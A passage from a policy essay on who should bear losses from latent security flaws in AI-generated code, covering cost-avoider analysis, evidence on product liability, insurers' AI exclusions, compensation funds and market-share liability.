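The answer can reverse if some products are much more dangerous than others. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 products are harmless recipe apps, and the other 500 are heating controllers that could each cause a €2 million loss. The average expected loss is still €1,000 per product. But reviewing only the controllers costs €1.5 million and removes €9 million of the expected loss, which is cheaper and more effective than correcting the model. The product makers are now the cheapest cost avoiders, because they know which products are dangerous.

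If the flaw reaches all 10,000 products through one shared library, a single €3,000 review of that library can replace 10,000 separate reviews. The volunteer who maintains the library is then by far the cheapest cost avoider, but is also the person least able to pay, and the law exempts them. The product makers could pay for the review at 30 cents each, much as some large companies did for OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

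Several parties may also each take precautions without knowing what the others have done. Suppose the possible loss is €500,000. A review saves €4,500 if the model still has the flaw, but only €1,800 if the provider has corrected it. A maker that doesn't know about the correction may therefore waste €3,000 on a review.

The example also assumes that everyone can pay. If a maker has only €50,000, its expected loss from a 1% chance of causing €2 million in damage is at most €500, so it will not spend €3,000 on a review, even though the review would save other people far more. A contractual cap on liability has a similar effect on a provider whose customers seek recourse. Shavell left out the cost of running the legal system, which can easily exceed the value of a €9,000 claim.

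### Whether liability changes what software makers do

Liability can prevent harm only if companies respond to the threat of having to pay. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) argues that software vendors rush poor products to market because their customers bear most of the harm. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. The better-known tests of liability come from other industries, and most found little benefit.

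Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reviewed that evidence. American makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on product liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. A study of car deaths from 1950 to 1988 found that product liability had essentially no effect. Lawsuits over one childhood vaccine rose from an average of two a year to 217 within a decade, but the vaccine stayed the same. In five case studies of vehicle safety, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank, manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to fears for their reputation.

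Liability can make accidents more likely. A 1994 law freed makers of small aircraft from liability once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared planes on either side of that age. The end of liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, according to a passage quoted in *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (Mother Jones, 2013). Modest changes in how much and how people flew seem to explain most of the fall. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability costs had earlier cut sales of new planes by 90%, and that owners kept flying old ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%.

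The pilots' result is probably not very relevant to heating controllers, because a family cannot make a hidden login flaw less dangerous by using its heating more carefully. The finding about old planes is more worrying, because if liability makes new controllers expensive, some people will keep old ones that no longer receive updates.

Polinsky and Shavell's case against liability is also less convincing for latent flaws. They argue, mainly about widely sold products, that liability adds little where customers and regulators already push companies towards safety. But they accept that customers push less when harm is rare, hard to trace or delayed by years, and harm from a latent flaw is often all three. Regulators approve the design of an aircraft before it goes on sale, but most heating controllers will reach the market without any outside inspection.

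There is much less evidence about software. Woods (2024), in *Software Liability and Insurance*, notes that technology companies already buy insurance against claims over errors in their products, which may weaken any effect of liability on their behaviour. In an earlier paper, Woods found that vendors that voluntarily promise to cover some of the costs if their security product fails had better-reviewed products than other vendors. This is most likely because good vendors can afford to make such promises, so the result doesn't show that the promises improved the products.

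Other kinds of pressure on vendors have more support. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites evidence that vendors fix flaws faster when someone discloses them publicly. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, agrees that the burden should move away from users but calls tort liability the wrong way to do it. Lipner prefers requiring vendors to show how they develop software, as US rules for federal suppliers did until January 2026.

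No study appears to have compared software flaws before and after a change in liability. The EU's new directive will let researchers do this by comparing products launched before and after 9 December 2026. They will have only about a year before the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin, after which it will be hard to tell which law caused any improvement.

### Insurance, and the exclusions for AI

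In the heating case, the company's general liability insurance would normally pay for the burst pipes. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance covers claims from customers, such as the hotel chain, whose product or service failed. The chain's own cyber insurance might cover its lost bookings, depending on how the policy treats an attack on a supplier's device. The family may not need to sue, since most homeowners have property insurance (96% in the United States, according to Polinsky and Shavell).

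An insurer can pay victims even if the product maker has no savings. Insurance also lets the maker pay a regular premium instead of facing a small chance of ruin, and an insurer can charge less to a company that reviews its code. But insurers have begun to exclude AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for nearly any claim connected with AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

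*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force and no policy approved by state regulators was available to replace the lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that the exclusions are spreading through both general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and that most clients have not checked theirs. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has an interest in the problem, but the other reports are consistent with her claim.

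Many other policies don't mention AI. A think tank has warned that this silence could lead to disputes over claims, as reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Where a policy does exclude AI, coverage will depend largely on how courts read the exclusion. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects fights over coverage, and American courts often interpret "arising out of" broadly. A court might have to decide whether the burst pipes arose out of generative AI, because an agent wrote the login check, or out of an attack on an ordinary device.

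These exclusions give product makers a new reason not to record who wrote their code. An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a careful company with a signed record that an agent wrote lines 40 to 95 could lose its cover, while a company with no records might keep it.

Latent flaws make this worse because general liability policies usually cover harm that happens during the policy year, and errors-and-omissions policies usually cover claims made during it. The heating company therefore needs cover in 2029 for the attack of March 2029. But an insurer could add an AI exclusion at the January 2029 renewal, when the faulty check is already in thousands of homes.

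Insurers have good reason to be cautious. If the 10,000 products in the first example fail independently, about 100 will fail, and an insurer that covers them all can expect to pay between €8 million and €12 million. If one attacker could make them all fail on the same night, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing €1 billion. The average is €10 million in both cases, but few insurers could survive €1 billion in claims.

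To limit this risk, an insurer would have to know how many of its customers depend on the same model. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which studies expert services that use AI, notes that firms don't disclose which models they use, but that researchers can now estimate how much models have in common from how often they fail together. Until insurers can make such estimates for code, excluding AI from their policies may be crude, but it isn't irrational.

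### Compensation funds

Article 8(5) of the Product Liability Directive covers victims who cannot collect compensation because no party is liable under the directive, or because the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist. It allows member states to use existing compensation schemes for particular sectors or set up new ones, preferably without public money. Such a scheme could pay a family harmed by an app whose uninsured builder has gone bankrupt. Member states don't have to create one, and none appears to have done so for software.

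*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests pooled funds for AI harms whose exact cause is hard to prove, to complement ordinary liability. One model is the American vaccine fund, financed by a tax on every dose. About six in ten of its awards come from settlements that leave open whether the vaccine caused the injury. Another model is the insurance pool that nuclear operators must pay into.

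A levy on coding tools could work in the same way. If the €4 million left after the provider's correction were split equally among a million subscribers, each would pay €4. Victims would not need an expert witness or a provenance record, and the fund could pay for harm from open models that have no provider to sue.

A flat levy, however, gives each provider too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose a provider with a fifth of the market could spend €2 million on a correction that saves the fund €6 million. Its own levy would fall by only €1.2 million, so it would not make the correction. The fund could charge providers with worse records more, but it would then have to trace flaws to their models, which it was meant to avoid. A fund under Article 8(5) would also be limited to people injured by defective products, so the hotel chain would still receive nothing.

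### Sharing the loss by market share

American courts faced a similar problem in identifying who had caused the harm from DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the patients' daughters, but the disease took at least ten years to appear. By then, few of the daughters could find out which of about 200 companies had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled four to three that they could sue anyway. A victim had to sue companies that together had sold a "substantial" share of the drug. Each company would then pay in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

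The majority reasoned that careless companies should bear the loss before an innocent victim does, and that each would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay even if it had probably not hurt the person suing, and that nobody knew what "substantial" meant. In a later case, the Supreme Court of California decided that 10% of the market was too little to count as substantial. In 1992, the Dutch Supreme Court went further and allowed a DES victim to claim the full amount from any one maker.

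If market-share liability applied to code, a provider with 40% of the market would pay €3,600 of the family's €9,000. As with DES, the evidence would be missing partly because so much time had passed. A provider could no longer escape liability by deleting its logs, and it might keep them longer to prove that its model had not written the check.

But every company made DES from the same formula, while AI models differ. Suppose provider A has 40% of the market and its model leaves out the device check in 10% of cases. Provider B has 10% of the market, but its model leaves out the check in 60% of cases. B's model is responsible for more of the missing checks than A's, yet A would pay four times as much. A court could adjust the shares by testing the models, if the versions from 2027 still exist.

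The market is also harder to define. Everyone in *Sindell* agreed that the drug was DES, whereas a person may have written the login check without any AI. People can also run open models on their own computers, where nobody counts the sales. If a court ignored these possibilities, commercial providers would pay for mistakes by human programmers and by models they never sold.

Market shares may therefore be more useful for setting a fund's levy than for deciding a lawsuit. A levy only has to be roughly fair over thousands of cases, and it doesn't require a judge to hold a particular provider responsible for a particular family's pipes.
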